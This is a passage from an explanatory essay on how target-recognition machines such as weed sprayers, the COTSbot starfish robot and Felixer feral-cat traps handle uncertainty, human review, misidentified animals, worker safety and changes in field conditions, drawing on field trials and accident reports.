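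Like the two-way threshold rule, this one needs calibrated scores, especially near the upper limit. If only 95% of the things scored 0.99 were targets, the average loss from acting on them would be 5, and the machine should have asked. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows the exact probabilities in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Small errors away from the limits don't change the decision, since a machine that acts above 0.8 treats scores of 0.88 and 0.96 alike.

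### When the person is slow, overloaded or wrong

If half the targets have gone by the time the person replies, the expected loss from asking in the same example is 2 + 5*p*, and the range of *p* in which asking is worthwhile shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.93. A See & Spray works too fast for anyone to answer in time. The software could save the picture to improve a later version, but the sprayer still needs a default for whether to spray the plant.

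Asking too many questions has a similar effect. If a machine refers 60 cases an hour to someone who can judge 40, then after eight hours 160 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait four hours. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while limiting the share of cases referred. Engineers can get much the same result by raising *c* until the workload is manageable. At *c* = 5, the machine refers only cases between 0.5 and 0.95. The cost of asking can also differ from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a machine could ask less often at night, when it would have to wake someone.

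A person who makes mistakes changes the lower limit most. Suppose the reviewer gets 5% of targets and 5% of non-targets wrong. Asking then costs

2 + 0.05 × [100(1 − *p*) + 10*p*],

and the range worth referring runs from about 0.48 to 0.97. Most things that score 0.3 are not targets, and if the reviewer approves even a few of them, at a cost of 100 each, the damage outweighs the targets saved. It is cheaper to leave these things alone without asking. If the reviewer were wrong more than 39% of the time, asking would never be worthwhile.

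This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the machine's, which is optimistic when both rely on the same blurred picture. A reviewer who has approved a hundred correct proposals in a row may also stop looking closely, and the same concern arises when officers approve targets that military software proposes. A supervisor can measure the reviewer's error rate by mixing in pictures whose correct answers are known.

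### The COTSbot

Developers can reduce human approval in stages, as they did with a robot built to kill starfish on the Great Barrier Reef. The crown-of-thorns starfish eats coral, and the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2015) attributes an estimated 40% of the reef's total decline in coral cover to it. Divers used to inject each starfish many times. After researchers at James Cook University found that one injection of bile salts was enough, the QUT roboticist Matthew Dunbabin and his colleagues built the COTSbot, an underwater vehicle that could give more than 200 injections in a trip of up to eight hours.

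Crown-of-thorns starfish are native to the reef, and ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish* reports that one on 2.5 acres of coral does little damage, while fifteen are unsustainable. Whether a starfish is a legitimate target therefore depends partly on how many others are nearby. A picture of one animal doesn't show this, so people have to make that judgment when they choose where to send the robot.

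An early version of the starfish-detection software looked for spiky texture and was about 65% accurate, partly because some corals are spiky too. The team then trained a classifier on underwater footage. Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke (2015), in *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish*, describe a laboratory test in which a robotic arm moved a camera over life-size pictures of starfish on a reef. The pictures replaced 3D-printed starfish, which the software had rejected.

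The first sea trials, in Moreton Bay near Brisbane, tested the mechanical parts and the navigation. On the reef, the robot spent much of the trials tethered to a boat with a wireless link. The researchers watched through its cameras, checked every starfish it identified and approved each injection, according to Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2017). They let it inject without approval, while still monitoring it, only after it had worked well under these checks. The team would have learned from the checks how many of the proposed injections were wrong, but not how many starfish the robot had missed.

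When the robot's software was unsure, it took a photograph for a person to check later, and the team used the answers to improve the classifier. Any starfish in the photograph survived for the time being, which was acceptable because QUT planned to send divers a few days later to deal with those that remained. The team aimed for no wrong injections at all, although IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* calls the poison harmless to everything else on the reef. The needle could also lodge in the coral, and a diver would have to free it, so the developers considered some starfish too deeply embedded to be worth injecting, even when the identification was certain.

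The published detection figures are high but hard to interpret. IEEE Spectrum reported "well over 99%" in 2015, before the reef trials. ASME later reported 99% after several hundred runs, and QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* gives 99.4% accuracy. None of these pages separates recall from the false-positive rate or explains what the percentage measures. If it is the share of images classified correctly, and one image in 200 shows a starfish, software that never reported a starfish would be 99.5% accurate.

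QUT had planned to have the COTSbot working autonomously on the reef from December 2015. Rather than build a fleet, the team developed a smaller successor, RangerBot, which navigates with cameras instead of expensive sonar. ASME reported a target price of $5,000 to $10,000 each. QUT lists pest control among RangerBot's proven capabilities but doesn't say how many starfish it has killed. The project has also expanded into surveying reefs, testing water and delivering coral larvae. More recent work by the Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Expanding our toolkit in the fight against crown-of-thorns starfish* programme focuses on finding starfish and guiding control crews to the hotspots. Mistakes are easier to tolerate there, because a false detection only wastes a diver's trip.

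### Why recognising targets does not protect people

For almost any machine, people are a protected class. Making *A* enormous in Chow's rule protects them only if the score reflects the chance that the thing is a person. At *A* = 1,000,000 and *c* = 2, the machine would act only above a probability of 0.999998, but if the classifier has never learned "person", its score can't reflect the chance that a person is there.

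Neural networks usually convert raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses in its account of Chow's rule. The software raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a classifier for a packing robot knows only "box", "pallet" and "empty belt", and that a real box gets raw scores of 9, 4 and 4. Its probability of being a box is

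*e*⁹ / (*e*⁹ + *e*⁴ + *e*⁴) ≈ 98.7%.

A man leaning over the belt might get scores of 1, −4 and −4. His box score is far lower than the real box's, but the differences between the scores are the same, so he also gets a 98.7% probability of being a box. With the costs in the earlier example, the robot would act without asking.

Adding a "person" class to the target classifier helps, but the training images can't show every posture, garment and angle, and a dirty lens can hide a person from even a very good classifier. The machine therefore needs a separate function to protect people, one that stops it regardless of the classifier's output. This function can stop the machine whenever anything enters its work area and allow movement only while its sensors show the area to be clear, so it doesn't have to recognise a person.

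The protective function also has to be independent. Suppose a classifier misses a person once in 100 times and a second detector misses one once in 1,000 times. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in 100,000 times. If both use the same camera, a dirty lens can make them fail together, and the rate of joint failure could be almost as bad as one in 1,000.

### The death in Goseong

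On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a bell pepper packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. The robot lifted boxes of peppers and stacked them on pallets. Its arm pressed him against the conveyor belt, and he died of injuries to his head and chest.

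According to the first reports, the robot had apparently failed to tell the man from the boxes. The Korea Times (2023) cited the news agency Yonhap for this account, and the Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* said the police believed it. The account spread widely, and the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 599* still records it.

By Thursday, two days after the accident, the police were giving a different account. Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, quotes the head of investigations at the local police station, who said the robot was not an advanced AI machine and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Police thought human error was more likely than a machine fault but were still investigating both. Another officer, who did not want to be named, said security video showed the man approaching the robot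 with a box in his hands. The robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and the officer thought the box had probably triggered it. He denied that the robot had confused the man with a box.

The death, the man's task and the kind of machine are well established, but the cause is not, because the accounts rely on what police said in the first two days and none reports the outcome of the investigation. The explanation involving a box in the man's hands is more specific and draws on video, but it comes from one anonymous officer.

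If that officer was right, the robot's target profile worked as designed, because the sensor detected a box and the arm reached for it. A more accurate box detector would have made no difference, since the danger arose because a person was holding the box. If the first reports were right, better recognition might have saved him. A separate function that stopped the arm while anyone was within reach could have protected him in either case.

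Very simple sensors can cause the same kind of accident. WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes a death at a fertiliser factory in Western Australia, where a machine operator accidentally set off a light sensor. A robot's arm moved and trapped him against the steel rollers where it picked up its loads.

### Layers of protection

Designers usually combine several protective measures, because each one fails in different circumstances. Machinery standards set out how reliable the measures must be.

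**Presence sensors** stop a machine when something crosses a light beam, steps on a mat or enters the area that a laser scanner covers. Safety-rated sensors also monitor themselves and stop the machine when they detect a fault. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 80 cm in the half second that an arm might take to stop, so the beam has to be more than 80 cm from the arm. A beam across the entrance detects people only as they cross it, so it may miss someone who is already inside when a colleague restarts the machine. If engineers switch the beam off to let boxes through, a person may be able to follow them.

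Dirt and debris can also block a sensor. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) investigates the death of a 45-year-old man at an American water-bottling company, where the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on him. Strips of plastic torn from pallet wrapping often obstructed the vehicles' sensors. If this stops a vehicle many times a day, workers get used to clearing the strips and restarting it, which takes them close to the forks.

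**Speed and force limits** reduce the harm when a machine touches someone. Halving the speed of an arm cuts its kinetic energy by three-quarters and gives people more time to move away. These limits matter most for robots that work beside people, which *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes from traditional robots in cages. But a slow arm can still crush someone against a fixed surface if it keeps pushing, so it also needs a limit on force. The Asia Business Daily reports that industrial robots in South Korea injured or killed 355 people between 2011 and 2020, of whom 187 were caught or pinched and 121 were in collisions. A force limit is difficult to apply to a machine that lifts heavy boxes, and it offers little protection from a sharp tool and none from a herbicide nozzle.

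**Exclusion zones** keep people and machines apart. A fence can enclose a robot, with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate. For a sprayer or an underwater robot, the boundary may exist only on a map, as it does for the protected plant at the edge of the soybean field. Such a boundary depends on the accuracy of the map and the positioning system, and doesn't protect a person who walks into the working area. Fences can have gaps. At the fertiliser factory in Western Australia, someone had added a gate after the robot went into service, and people could squeeze through an unguarded gap without triggering any safety device.

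Fences also protect people least during repairs and inspections, when workers have to go inside. In September 2026, another robot killed a man at a plant of the food company Ottogi SF in Goseong county. According to NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), which draws on a company disclosure, two workers had gone in to check a fault in a machine that stacks goods on pallets. One came out, believed the other had also left, and pressed the reset button. The man still inside was tidying products on a pallet when the machine started to move, as 설 (2026) reports in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, and he died four days later.

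The usual safeguard for such work is to switch off the power and have each person who enters put their own padlock on the switch, with a tag explaining why it is off. Nobody can restart the machine until the last person has come out and removed their lock. 최 (2026), in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, reports that South Korea's labour ministry found nobody had done this at the Ottogi plant, and that the dead man's normal job was driving a forklift. If he had locked the power switch, his colleague could not have restarted the robot by pressing reset.

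## What happens when the machine meets things it was not built around?

Developers test a machine on the things they expect it to encounter. When farmers or rangers use it somewhere else, three kinds of change can make it perform worse. Familiar things can look different, as when shadows fall across weeds the software can normally recognize. The mix of things can change, so that ten native animals approach a trap for every cat, where before it was one. And new kinds of things can appear, such as an animal that doesn't live where the engineers developed the trap.

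A distribution shift affects the machine's errors differently depending on what changes. If familiar things look different, its recall and false-positive rate change. If only the mix of things changes, its error rate for each kind stays the same, but its precision changes. Its overall false-positive rate also changes, because it is an average over all the kinds of non-target the machine meets. If a new kind of thing appears, the machine's error rate on it is unknown until someone measures it.

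### Weed detectors in another field

In *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of detector on four collections of weed photographs and tested each detector on the other collections. Two of the collections came from drones flying 25 feet above fields in the same part of Mississippi. One had 637 photographs of pigweed in soybeans, and the other had 590 of weeds in cotton. The third collection had 207 photographs from a low-flying drone, and the fourth had 5,648 taken at ground level in cotton. The researchers used a standard score from 0 to 100, which is higher when a detector finds more of the weeds and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the labeller's box well enough.

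| Training pictures | Score on the soybean pictures |
|---|---|
| Soybeans, from a drone | 76.8 |
| Cotton, from a drone at the same height | 57.8 |
| Cotton, from the ground | 6.0 |
| Low-flying drone | 4.1 |

The two lowest scores are lower than a farmer should expect, because the apparent size of the weeds differs enormously between these collections, while a sprayer's cameras stay at roughly the same height. The 19-point drop between cotton and soybeans is a better guide to the effect of changing fields, but the drop depends on the direction of the change. The soybean detector scored only 7.5 on the cotton pictures, though even a detector trained on those pictures scored only 37.4.

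*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* reports the same lopsided pattern after reducing its collections to a single class, "weed". Detectors that scored well on their own collection did much worse on others, though they transferred better between collections with similar weeds or similar photography.

These comparisons change the crop, the weeds and the camera together, so they can't show which change lowers performance. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod* (2026) separates some of the causes in a test on cowpea flowers. A detector scored 76.3 on varieties and surroundings like those in its training pictures and 74.6 on unfamiliar varieties. Its score fell to about 65 on pictures from a different year, and to between 50.6 and 60.8 when both the site and the varieties were new. The result may not apply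 to weeds, but it suggests that a detector that has learned the right plants can still fail the next season.

Such a drop would not show up in many published scores. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices*, report scores of up to 86.9 for weeds among soybeans. All their pictures came from one field in North Dakota in the summer of 2022. The researchers joined the drone photographs into a single map, cut it into overlapping squares, and randomly assigned the squares to training or testing. A test square could therefore lie next to a training square and even show some of the same ground. The scores are a fair way to compare the detectors on that field, but weak evidence of how well they would work on another farm.

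Sometimes a model fails completely. *WeedsGalore* describes a test on a maize field near Potsdam, where half of the plots were unsprayed and full of weeds. A model trained on the WeedsGalore drone pictures of maize detected the heavy weed cover in those plots, but a model trained on a different collection found no vegetation at all. A farmer who saw the second model's map could easily think the field was free of weeds.

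### Shadows in the sugarcane

In *Weed Detection in Challenging Field Conditions*, Saleh, Hatano and Azghadi (2025) studied the effect of lighting. They had about 975 labelled photographs of sugarcane infested with Guinea grass, a weed that looks much like the crop. Some were taken in clear, well-lit paddocks and some in darker ones with strong shadows. They cut each photograph into quarters and trained a classifier to tell whether a quarter contained the weed.

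The classifier scored 0.88 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Heat maps showed which parts of each picture most influenced its answers. In many pictures, those parts were shadows or background rather than the leaves of the weed, so the classifier was in effect using shadow as a proxy for Guinea grass.

The counts in the paper suggest a reason. Guinea grass made up about 7% of the labelled plants in the well-lit paddocks and about 36% in the shadowy ones. A classifier trained on both could therefore improve its accuracy by associating shadow with weeds, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

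Nobody has measured how much the shadows hurt performance in this case. The score was also 0.88 when the researchers trained and tested on both sets of paddocks together, and they did not report results for a classifier trained only on well-lit paddocks and tested only on shadowy ones. The heat maps suggest that performance could drop where shadows and weeds no longer appear together, for example under cloud.

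### How the Felixer recognises a cat

Ecologists have counted how the Felixer trap classified animals of each species, and their results show what happens when a machine meets new kinds of animal. The trap's older models classify an animal using four laser rangefinders arranged in a diamond. *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) and *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) describe the criteria an animal must meet before the trap fires.

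1. It must break the left and right beams at the same time and at about the same distance from the trap, by default within 30 cm of each other. A cat walking past side-on does this.
2. It must not break the top beam, which blocks firing. People, vehicles and medium-sized or larger dogs are tall enough to break it.
3. Its legs must break the bottom beam, but only briefly. If something blocks this beam for longer than a walking cat's legs would, the trap holds its fire.
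4. It must move at about the speed of a walking cat or fox. The shot would probably miss a faster animal, and a slower one may be a grazing kangaroo.

None of these tests is specific to cats. Together they describe a longish body at a certain height, on legs of a certain length, walking past at a certain pace.

Many cats fail the tests too. Wayne and colleagues went through the traps' records of 134 cat passes in the forests of Western Australia. In 19% of them the bottom beam did not register the legs as expected, in 11% the cat was too fast, in 9% it broke only one of the side beams, and in 8% it was too slow. The researchers had caused some of the slow passes by putting monitoring cameras within a few metres of the traps at the first site, where cats apparently noticed them and paused. Nine cats there moved too slowly to be identified, but after the team moved the cameras further away,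 only two did at all the later sites.

### From the desert to Tasmania

Early trials on the Australian mainland were reassuring. For *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020) set 20 armed traps for six weeks in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock in arid South Australia. The traps fired 33 times, always at cats. None fired at the 1,024 other things that passed, including bettongs and bilbies (both small marsupials), birds, lizards, people and vehicles.

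In a less successful early trial, summarised by Wayne and colleagues, the traps identified 21 of 218 passing tammar wallabies as targets. The cause was a rock that blocked one of the sensors, not a change in the profile.

Tasmania has native carnivores about the size of a cat, so Rickards and colleagues tested the trap there before anyone armed it. In 2020 and early 2021 they ran it in photo-only mode at nine field sites and two wildlife parks in Tasmania and one reserve in New South Wales. They were especially worried about quolls, spotted marsupials that resemble cats in size and shape, and they also watched for the stockier Tasmanian devils. The traps recorded 4,376 passes by identifiable animals.

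| Animal | Passes | Share identified as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feral cat | not given here | 48.1% |
| Tasmanian devil | 528 | 23.1% |
| Common wombat | 25 | 12% |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 45 | 6.7% |
| Tasmanian pademelon (a small wallaby) | 329 | 1.8% |
| Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 0.2% |
| Eastern quoll | 154 | 0% |

The trap would have fired at almost none of the quolls, which people had feared it would mistake for cats, but at nearly one devil in four. The photographs suggest why. A spotted-tailed quoll weighs about as much as a cat but has shorter legs, so its body probably blocks the bottom beam. An eastern quoll is so small that it would probably break the bottom beam and only one of the side beams. Most quolls also bounded past, while cats usually walked. Devils resemble cats in size, body shape and gait, which are the features the lasers measure.

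Comparing animals' measurements with each test in the profile is therefore a better way to find out which are at risk than asking which look like cats. Someone might have predicted this result before the trial by measuring Tasmanian devils and studying film of them walking.

The evidence on quolls and devils is fairly strong. Rickards and colleagues also cite an unpublished trial in which the trap identified none of more than 4,000 passing spotted-tailed quolls as a target. The figures for wombats and kangaroos are based on three identifications each and could easily be far off. Some of the passes came from captive animals going back and forth, so the 528 devil passes were not made by 528 different devils.

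### When devils outnumber cats

How many shots would hit devils depends on how many devils and cats live nearby. Suppose ten devils pass an armed trap for every cat. With the Tasmanian rates, the share of shots aimed at devils would be

(10 × 0.231) / (10 × 0.231 + 1 × 0.481) ≈ 83%.

If equal numbers of devils and cats passed the trap, devils would receive 32% of the shots. With one devil for every ten cats, their share would be under 5%, and on an island without devils it would be zero. The trap would be equally good at telling devils from cats in every case. Spotted-tailed quolls, by contrast, would receive only about 4% of the shots even if ten passed for every cat.

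A land manager therefore needs to know two things about each species, the rate at which the trap misidentifies it and how often it passes the trap. The misidentification rate can come from a trial elsewhere if the animals and the set-up are similar, but how often the species passes has to be measured at the site.

### Being shot at and being killed

A devil that the trap fires at dies only if the gel hits it, the devil licks the gel off, and it swallows enough to kill an animal of its weight.

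Each cartridge contains 8 mg of the poison 1080. Toxicologists describe a poison's strength by the dose, per kilogram of body weight, that kills half the animals given it. Dividing 8 mg by this dose gives the weight of the heaviest animal that would receive it from one cartridge. The doses below come from Rickards and colleagues for the first three animals and from Wayne and colleagues for the rest.

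| Animal | Dose that kills half, mg per kg | Heaviest animal that gets this dose from one cartridge |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian devil | 4.2 | 1.9 kg |
| Common wombat | 1.5 | 5.3 kg |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 0.29 | 28 kg |
| Western grey kangaroo | 47 | 0.17 kg |
| Feral cat | 0.35 | 23 kg |
| Dingo or wild dog | 0.11 | 73 kg |

Young devils become independent at around 2.5 kg. At that weight, a devil would have to swallow the gel from about 1.3 cartridges to receive the dose, and an 8 kg adult would need just over four. Some animals die from less than this dose, so a single shot could still kill a young devil that swallowed all the gel. Devils might also become ill without dying. Rickards and colleagues list seizures, lethargy and harm to young in the pouch among the possible effects, though the poison leaves a mammal's body within about a day.

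Nobody knows how much of the gel a devil would lick off. Wayne, Maxwell and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ grooming trap trials for conservation in the jarrah forest*, note that the marsupials the trap misidentified in Western Australia don't groom compulsively as cats do. An animal that kept coming back could receive several doses, but the bang and the impact of the gel would probably deter it. In the Tasmanian field trials, the researchers saw only 2 of 38 recognisable devils more than once.

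The harm from a wrong shot depends heavily on the species and the region. One cartridge puts a 25 kg eastern grey kangaroo at serious risk, while a western grey of the same weight would have to swallow the contents of about 147 to face the same risk.

### Conservative and standard modes

Operators of the laser models can choose between two modes, as farmers can choose the sensitivity of a sprayer. Conservative mode applies stricter tests of height, speed and leg movement. Standard mode accepts more cats, but also more things that are not cats.

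Wayne and colleagues used both modes in the forests of south-western Australia, partly with armed traps and partly with traps that only took photographs.

| Identified as targets | Conservative mode | Standard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Feral cats | 38 of 105 (36%) | 16 of 29 (55%) |
| Foxes | 79 of 239 (33%) | 15 of 39 (38%) |
| Native animals | 1 of 4,296 (0.02%) | 28 of 3,733 (0.75%) |

The team used the two modes at different sites, and the conservative total includes 793 passes by captive numbats (small termite-eating marsupials) at Perth Zoo. Even within a single species, though, the traps made fewer errors in conservative mode. They misidentified none of 933 woylies (small kangaroo-like marsupials) in that mode, compared with 18 of 1,697 in standard mode.

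Although the error rate was only 0.75%, native animals made up nearly half of the animals that the traps identified as targets in standard mode (28 of 59), because they vastly outnumbered cats and foxes. Of the 26 shots that armed traps fired in standard mode, 7 were at native animals.

The researchers still consider standard mode acceptable in this forest, and the lethal doses support that view. All 28 animals belonged to species in which an average adult would have to swallow at least seven cartridges' worth of poison to receive the dose that kills half the animals given it. Under the threshold rule, a looser setting makes sense here because a wrong action does very little harm. The same reasoning would not apply to eastern grey kangaroos. Rickards and colleagues used conservative mode for only one week and recorded too few passes to tell whether it would protect devils.

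### The regulator's limit

The Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA) lets operators arm a Felixer only if it misidentifies no more than 0.5% of non-target animals. The agency does not count errors involving some species that tolerate the poison well, including woylies and western grey kangaroos. The limit applies to all other non-target species together, so whether a Felixer meets it depends on which animals walk past.

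Wayne and colleagues found that traps in standard mode at one site had an error rate of 1.5% under the regulator's rules, three times the limit, because the team had deliberately placed them beside thickets full of tammar wallabies. At another site, the same model in the same mode had a rate of 0.1%.

A pooled limit can also hide a serious problem with one species. If a trap misidentified 23.1% of devils and nothing else, it would stay within the 0.5% limit as long as devils made up no more than about 2% of the non-target animals. At a site with many possums and wallabies, the trap could meet the limit while shooting at almost one in four devils. A separate limit for each vulnerable species would prevent this, but operators would need enough passes by each of those species to measure its misidentification rate.

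### Thirty months in the Strzelecki Desert

The longest published field trial, described in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps for the control of feral* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024), used up to nine armed traps in the dunes of Sturt National Park, north-western New South Wales, between 2021 and 2023. The traps fired at 292 of the 1,144 cats that passed, or about a quarter.

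The sensors recorded 17,425 interactions, and the traps fired at only 11 things that were neither cats nor foxes. Pedler and colleagues report this as a target specificity of 99.93%. Eight of the 11 were red kangaroos, one was a euro (another kind of kangaroo), one was a bilby and one was a tumbleweed in a dust storm. The kangaroos were moving slowly on all fours, which lowered their bodies to the height of the side beams. The bilby passed a trap in standard mode after staff had altered the ground in front of the sensors by dragging the track smooth to look for cat footprints.

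The 99.93% includes many things that the trap was unlikely to shoot, such as 2,389 vehicles, more than 5,500 small rodents and about 3,500 triggers with no obvious animal. The error rate for kangaroos was 0.4% in conservative mode and 2.3% in standard mode. Those figures are more useful to a manager whose land has many kangaroos and few vehicles.

Precision was nevertheless high, with 293 of 304 shots (96%) correct, partly because the team placed traps where cats were common. Early in the trial, traps beside predator-proof fences fired at cats about five times as often as traps on tracks away from the fences.

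The share of cats the Felixer fired at rose from 20–23% in conservative mode to 40–43% in standard mode. Earlier trials had reported up to 82%, and Pedler and colleagues think the manufacturer's later software was stricter. Their own trial included 11 software upgrades, so results for the Felixer, like those for a sprayer, need to include a version number.

A cat that a trap misses may walk past again, so even a low chance of firing on each pass can add up. One young cat that had got into a fenced reserve walked past traps six times before one fired and killed it on the seventh. But cats can learn to avoid the traps. When staff loaded too few cartridges, the mechanism made a loud noise and released no gel. A collared cat that experienced this never appeared in front of a trap again during nine months of tracking. The shots were also not always fatal, since traps fired at nine cats with tracking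 collars and six died.

John Read, who heads the company that makes the Felixer, co-wrote the South Australian, Tasmanian and Strzelecki papers. There is no sign that his involvement distorted the counts. The product's worst result, on devils, is in a paper he co-wrote, and the independently written report from Western Australia gives broadly similar rates for cats.

### The camera model and pet cats

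In the Strzelecki trial, the newer Felixers with cameras fired at 44% of 123 passing cats and at nothing else, but they ran for only 601 nights. At the older models' rate, that many nights would produce only one or two wrong shots on average, so the absence of any is weak evidence that the new model is safer.

A larger trial of the upgraded trap ran in the forests of Western Australia in 2025 and 2026. Page's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* reports that cat activity fell, but scientists were still analysing the data. It also credits the earlier trial there with cutting cat activity by up to 49%. However, Wayne and colleagues reported that activity at an untrapped comparison site fell by 44% over the same period, so the trap may have caused only part of the decline.

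*Feral cat management tool*, which is official guidance, warns that older units may pose an unacceptable risk to koalas, malleefowl (ground-nesting birds), Cape Barren geese and small dogs. Operators need training and a permit to use the poison. They must run each trap for at least two weeks without poison, keep within the 0.5% limit, notify neighbours and put up signs. They must not arm a trap during pupping season where protected dingoes are present.

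A pet cat and a feral cat can have the same size, gait and coat, so even better image recognition can't reliably tell them apart. The feral cat is a legitimate target because nobody owns it. Ownership is another property that the sensors can't detect, and the usual proxy for it is distance from houses. Dempster's *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* describes state rules that allow the trap only on specified public land. A senior land manager has to apply for the permit, and the authorities expect most of the traps to be in remote places.

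Owners can also give a pet a Bluetooth tag that switches off the trap when the animal comes near. If the tag is lost or its battery is flat, the trap may kill the pet, whereas a lost mark on food packaging only wastes plastic. Nobody can tag the feral cats instead, so tags work better as a backup to keeping traps far from pets than as a replacement for it.

Distance also has to allow for how far a poisoned cat travels before it dies. Collared cats in the Strzelecki trial died up to 700 metres from the trap, and some others may have travelled 1,300 metres. The poison breaks down slowly in a carcass, and dogs are extremely sensitive to it. Pedler and colleagues therefore advise caution near homes and public areas and call for tests of how much poison remains in dead cats.

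### Surveying the site first

The most direct way to deal with new kinds of animal is to run the trap without poison, because the same software makes the decisions and a mistake produces only a photograph. This shows which species are present and how often the trap would shoot at them. If a species is rare, researchers can test the trap on it elsewhere. Earlier trials had not included numbats, so the Western Australian team took two traps to Perth Zoo and recorded 793 passes within a week. Neither trap identified any of the animals as a target.

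A short survey can miss animals that seldom pass. If a species walks past a trap once every 30 days on average, and the visits are random, a two-week survey has about a 63% chance of missing it. That is too short for a species that is both rare and vulnerable. A survey in one season also misses migrants that pass through in another season and young animals that have yet to leave their mothers.

Identification rates measured in a survey may also differ from rates in use. In Western Australia, the traps identified 52% of passing cats in conservative mode when they only took photographs, but 31% when they were armed. Wayne and colleagues suspect that resident cats repeatedly walked past unarmed traps in a relaxed way, while armed traps killed such cats or frightened them off, so the cats left to be counted were harder to identify.

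### Restricting where and when the trap runs

If a survey finds a vulnerable species, the surest response is to keep the trap away from it, which doesn't require better software. Rickards and colleagues suggest using Felixers on islands that have no devils. In Western Australia, the team moved one trap away from a spot with many woylies before arming it, and recommended keeping traps in standard mode away from wallaby thickets.

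Timing is less dependable. In theory, managers could switch the traps off while young devils, the ones most at risk from a single dose, are leaving their mothers. But a contagious cancer has changed the devils' breeding, and young animals now appear over a much longer part of the year, which shortens the period when the traps can safely run.

Keeping the traps out of areas where Tasmanian devils live also means the traps kill no cats there. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much the cats threaten other wildlife and how well shooting or cage traps would work instead.

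### Retraining on the new surroundings

When familiar things look different in a new place, developers can retrain the software with pictures from that place. Prabhakar and colleagues retrained their cotton detector with a few labelled soybean pictures. With five pictures, its score on soybeans rose from 57.8 to 66.7, and with 25 it reached 80.0, slightly better than a detector trained only on soybeans. But 25 labelled cotton pictures raised the soybean detector's score on cotton only from 7.5 to 9.4.

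Even the good results needed more labels than the numbers include, because the researchers used a further set of labelled pictures from the new field to choose the best version of each retrained detector. A farmer would also need some, to make that choice and to check the result.

Methods that need no new labels for training gave inconsistent results. Two lowered the cotton detector's score on soybeans, to 50.3 and 42.8, though one raised its score on the ground-level cotton pictures from 31.8 to 42.3. In the sugarcane study, Saleh and colleagues had a trained detector label about 10,000 new pictures, then added those labels to the training data for a second detector. Recall rose from 77.1% to 78.2%. The paper's discussion gives the gain as about three percentage points, but its tables show 1.1. For weeds, at least, a few hours of labelling pictures from the new field seems more useful.

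Another approach is to let the operator name the target. *WeedExpert-R1* (2026) describes a model that looks for whatever weed the user asks for in words, so a grower could change the target without anyone redefining the list of classes. The model found weeds that were absent from the last stages of its training, but the evidence is a few selected examples. The operator still has to know what is growing in the field.

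Retraining comes too late for the first animal or plant of a new kind, because someone has to photograph it and recognise the problem before the machine can be retrained. A new version that spares koalas may also treat wallabies differently from the old one, so users need to repeat the survey after a major update.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Ideally, the software would recognise when an object is unlike anything it has seen before, and hold back or ask a person. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (2025) describes a contest that posed this problem. Entrants received training pictures of 1,000 species, but the test pictures included many other species and some things that were not plants. Each answer needed its own confidence between 0 and 1, independent of the others, so a program could give every known species a low score, which a classifier can't do if its probabilities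 have to add up to 1.

*WeedNet* (2025) reports on a weed classifier with a separate check for unfamiliar pictures. Given a random pair of pictures, one familiar and one unfamiliar, the check picked out the unfamiliar one about 96% of the time. When it had to sort pictures into the two groups, it got 89.6% right. An error rate of about one in ten is high for a trap that kills. The test also covered only certain kinds of unfamiliar picture, and the check may do worse on others.

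WeedNet can also output a list of possible species instead of one name. The list includes every species that scores above 0.097, a cut-off that the developers calculated so that the list should contain the correct species 95% of the time. A long list indicates uncertainty, so a sprayer could leave that plant for a person to identify. But the 95% applies only to plants like those the developers used to set the cut-off. If a plant's species is not one of WeedNet's classes, the list cannot include it but may still be short.

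A model's own uncertainty can also help to flag its errors. On the WeedsGalore pictures, uncertainty was highest in the areas that one version of the model classified wrongly. But unless designers build in a way to measure uncertainty, software can fail with no visible sign of it, as happened with the model that found no vegetation in the Potsdam field.

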